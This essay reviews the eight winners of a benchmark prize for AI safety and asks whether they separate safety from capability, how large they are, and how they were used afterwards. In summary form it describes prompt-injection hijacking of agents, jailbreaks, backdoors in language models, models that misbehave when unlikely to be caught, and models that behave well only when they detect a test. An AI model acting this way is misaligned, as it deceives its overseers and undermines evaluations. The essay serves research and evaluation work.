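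Cybench, AgentDojo and BackdoorLLM won $50,000 each. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Winners*, the judges stressed that these three could be applied to frontier models (the most advanced of the day), addressed existing safety problems, and used large datasets with broad coverage. Five more benchmarks won $20,000 each for what the center called innovative approaches to specific risks.

### The eight winners

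*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests models' hacking skill with 40 tasks from four competitions in which teams of security experts break into deliberately flawed systems to find a secret string. The fastest human teams took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours per task. The best of the eight models solved 17.5% of the tasks without hints, and no model solved a task that had taken the fastest humans more than 11 minutes.

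AgentDojo tests whether an AI agent can do ordinary office work, such as answering email or paying bills, while an attacker tries to hijack it. The attacker plants instructions in the material the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines 97 ordinary tasks with 27 attacker goals to make 629 security cases.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers backdoors in language models. It reports over 200 experiments with eight attacks on six models. It also tests seven defences, which mostly failed to detect or remove the backdoors.

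*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is the $20,000 winner most similar to Cybench, but it uses real software. The researchers rebuilt 40 web applications with critical security flaws listed in a US government database, and had agents attack them in a sealed environment. In some runs the agent received a description of the flaw, and in others it had to find the flaw itself.

*JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether jailbreaks designed for text-only models also work on models that handle images as well as text. It has 28,000 test cases, and the jailbreaks worked about half the time on average across ten models.

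Poser consists of 324 pairs of language models. In each pair, one model always behaves well in role-play scenarios, while the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to get caught. Researchers use the pairs to test methods of spotting the deceptive model from its internal workings alone.

The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) has over 13,000 questions on what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. Some test whether it can recognise its own writing or tell a test from real use. BioLP-bench, by sole author Igor Ivanov, tests whether models can find and correct mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for biology experiments.

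CAIS wrote that all four categories were well represented among the winners, but it didn't say which winner belonged to which category. The claim is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper that the categories came from. AgentDojo and JailBreakV clearly belong to Robustness, but no winner focuses on the other half of that category, accidents in unusual situations. Most of the other winners fit Monitoring. Poser could count as Alignment, but it tests detection methods and doesn't measure how well a model represents human values. The hacking benchmarks are the most likely candidates for Safety Applications, although they test attacks and not the defensive work that the paper described.

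### Do the winners separate safety from capabilities?

Several winners do not clearly meet the demand for this separation in the Center for AI Safety's launch post. At least three are benchmarks of dangerous capabilities, and a fourth, SAD, measures abilities that probably grow as models improve.

| Winner | What a high score means | Effect of greater general capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | The model solves more hacking tasks | Raises the score |
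| CVE-Bench | The agent breaks into more web applications | Raises the score |
| BioLP-bench | The model corrects more laboratory protocols | Very probably raises the score |
| SAD | The model knows more about itself and its situation | Probably raises the score |
| AgentDojo | Attackers succeed more often | Tended to raise the score in 2024 |
| JailBreakV | Jailbreaks succeed more often | Uncertain, though the larger model did worse in both families tested at two sizes |
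| BackdoorLLM | Hidden triggers work more often | Depends on the kind of backdoor |
| Poser | The detection method finds more deceptive models | Unclear, since Poser scores detection methods |

There are good reasons to count measuring a hazard as safety work. Developers need to know what harm a model could do before they can sensibly choose its safeguards, and governments need similar evidence to write sensible rules. Zhang and colleagues make the point about governments in defence of publishing Cybench. CAIS clearly counts such measurement as safety work, since it lists WMDP, its own test of hazardous knowledge, among its safety achievements for 2024. It also defended BioLP-bench by arguing that safe deployment requires knowing which models pose biosecurity risks.

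But CAIS's demand also covered how people would use a benchmark. The most direct way to get a higher score on Cybench is to build an agent that is better at hacking. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the release "may accelerate development of stronger cybersecurity agents". They argue that defenders can use the same agents to find and fix flaws, that other researchers had already released similar tools, and that the agents of 2024 couldn't do difficult tasks.

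The last reply was reasonable in 2024 but no longer holds. The point about similar tools is also weaker than it looks, because every team can say that its own release adds little, even if all the releases together add a lot. The defensive use is the best argument of the three, but it makes "progress" on Cybench hard to define. The judges were supposed to ask whether progress on a benchmark would be beneficial. For Cybench, that depends on who uses the agent, because a higher score is good for a company checking its own software and bad for a company whose software is under attack.

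BioLP-bench has a similar problem, since a model that can correct a protocol is useful to honest biologists too. SAD is different because situational awareness isn't harmful by itself, but a model that can tell when someone is testing it could behave well only during tests, which would make other safety benchmarks less trustworthy. A rising SAD score is therefore a useful warning, even if general exam scores rise for the same reasons.

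AgentDojo fits the demand best, because it scores usefulness and security separately. It measures usefulness by the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking, and security by the share of attacks that achieve their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones often tried to follow the attacker's instructions but couldn't carry them out.

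AgentDojo's third score is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task despite an attack and without harmful side effects. This score rose strongly with general capability, so a developer who quoted only this score could present an improvement in general capability as an improvement in security.

The judges evidently didn't treat the demand as a ban on measuring capabilities. They may have thought a benchmark only had to be clear about what it measures, and Cybench is clear that it measures hacking. All eight winners could meet that standard, but it does little to prevent the general advances that CAIS said it didn't want to encourage.

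### How large were the "large datasets"?

The $50,000 winners all have far fewer than the few thousand test items that Hendrycks recommends. Cybench has 40 tasks, AgentDojo has 629 cases, and BackdoorLLM most prominently reports its 200-odd experiments. SAD and JailBreakV, the winners that clearly meet his standard, got $20,000 each. The judges must have meant something else by "large", or given more weight to how broadly a benchmark covered its subject.

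The number of items in a benchmark can overstate how much information it provides. JailBreakV's 28,000 cases include 20,000 that Luo and colleagues made by pairing 5,000 text prompts with four kinds of image. They found that the choice of image made little difference to whether the jailbreak worked, so the 20,000 cases provide little more information than the 5,000 prompts would alone. All 28,000 cases derive from 2,000 harmful requests. AgentDojo's 629 cases reuse 27 attacker goals, so an agent that resists a goal in one case may well resist it in the others.

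Building a few thousand tasks for a benchmark like CVE-Bench would also take an enormous amount of work. Zhu and colleagues spent 5 to 24 hours setting up each application and confirming that its flaw was exploitable. At that rate, 2,500 tasks would take 12,500 to 60,000 hours, or roughly 6 to 30 years for one full-time worker. Hendrycks's advice makes sense for question-and-answer tests but is probably impractical for realistic hacking tasks.

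Cybench has so few tasks that small differences between models' scores are hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks and GPT-4o solved five when each had one attempt. When Zhang and colleagues gave both models three attempts with the same setup, each solved seven. The results still showed that every model was far below the best human teams, which was probably the more important finding in 2024.

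### Did the prize cause new work?

The competition probably did not prompt most of the winning benchmarks whose history is on record. JailBreakV appeared in April 2024, within about five weeks of the launch, and its reference list includes web pages that the team consulted on 12 January, so the team had almost certainly started before SafeBench opened. AgentDojo came out in June. Its developers had Swiss research funding, and they had presented it at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, before it won, according to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025).

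Cybench and BackdoorLLM followed in August 2024, five months after the launch, so the contest could more plausibly have influenced them. But Cybench had other backing. It grew out of a collaboration between two Stanford research centres, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, paid for the work.

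CVE-Bench is the most plausible exception. Its designers considered only flaws published between 1 May and 14 June 2024, so they can't have chosen the tasks before SafeBench opened. They released the paper in March 2025, just after entries closed. But they had enough reason to build it without a prize, since they had funding from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, and they thank the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, for contributing to the benchmark.

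The acknowledgements in the Cybench, AgentDojo, JailBreakV and CVE-Bench papers don't mention the contest. (JailBreakV's paper cites a "SafeBench", another unrelated dataset with the same name.) These omissions are only weak evidence, since researchers have little reason to thank a contest that hasn't paid them yet. Li and colleagues mention their prize in a footnote to a later version of the BackdoorLLM paper, where they call the contest "SafetyBench".

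The prize money suggests the same conclusion. An average of $2,500 per entry is excellent pay for the few hours it takes to submit a finished paper, but poor pay for building a benchmark. At 5 to 24 hours per task, preparing CVE-Bench's 40 tasks took between 200 and 960 hours, so the average return is between $2.60 and $12.50 an hour, before counting the time spent on the grading software, the experiments and the paper. A confident team would expect better odds, but the winning papers have 72 authors, so even the whole $250,000 comes to only about $3,500 each.

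Researchers also care about recognition, and a prize can bring a benchmark more users. Invariant Labs and Stanford Law School both publicised their wins. Gaining users would be a benefit even if the benchmarks already existed, because Hendrycks's argument for benchmarks depends on people using them.

In 2022, a commenter on *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* wanted large prizes to attract people from outside effective altruism. The results only partly fulfil that hope. Several winning teams came from university groups in computer science and security, but Cybench and CVE-Bench had funding from Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism, so the contest may have rewarded outsiders without attracting them to the subject.

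Another forum user worried that too few people had heard of the 2022 contest, and suggested that prize organisers spend an extra 10–20% of the prize pool on advertising. For SafeBench, that would have been $25,000 to $50,000, and the higher figure equals a first prize. Advertising is most useful when it reaches people early enough to start new work. Late in the contest, it would mainly have brought in more papers that already existed.

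SafeBench's effect on new work may have been greatest among the ninety or so entries that won no prize, since a student prompted by the contest to build a first benchmark was less likely to win than a team of experienced researchers. CAIS didn't list the losing entries when it announced the winners.

### What happened to the winners afterwards?

Some of the winning benchmarks were adopted quickly. By the time CAIS announced the results in April 2025, the American and British AI safety institutes and the developer Anthropic had used Cybench to evaluate frontier models. Dangerous-capability benchmarks like Cybench are meant for such evaluations, and this use probably helped it with the judges, who wanted benchmarks that worked on frontier models.

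CVE-Bench has become much less useful for telling top models apart because scores are close to saturation. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents, lists a best score of 12.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2025 and 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The starting figure is uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues report 13% in their abstract and up to 25% in their results, but the improvement over those eleven months is large by any of these figures.

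The 90% is a score on the original version of CVE-Bench. An agent could succeed with any of eight kinds of attack, and one agent in the launch tests did better without a description of the intended flaw because it found easier ways in. Auditors later found faults in the evaluation design, and in response the maintainers twice revised how the benchmark decides whether an attack has worked. Scores on the original may therefore overstate what agents can do, and researchers can't compare them directly with scores on the newer versions.

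Cybench is probably near saturation too. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues' agent solved 12.5% of Cybench with GPT-4o in one attempt. With a later version of GPT-4o, the same kind of agent solved 2.5% of CVE-Bench in five attempts, even when given descriptions of the flaws. A model that scores 90% on CVE-Bench, the harder benchmark, could probably solve most of Cybench, except perhaps some of the few tasks that took human teams many hours.

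AgentDojo has lasted better. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (May 2026), a study of prompt injection, used it as the main test for 13 models from six providers and found that their behaviour still varied substantially. One likely reason it has lasted is that Debenedetti and colleagues designed it so that researchers could keep adding attacks and defences. A fixed list of attacks would have become obsolete as developers learned to block them.

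*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which summarises a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in AI, names BackdoorLLM as one of the first benchmarks for backdoors in language models.

After the contest, CAIS said it would like to see more benchmarks as unusual as Poser and SAD, and more that cover agents, emerging capabilities and realistic settings. It doesn't seem to have offered new prizes for them. In December 2025, its project list, *CAIS Field Building*, still showed SafeBench as active, with the eight prizes it had already paid out and no mention of a second round.
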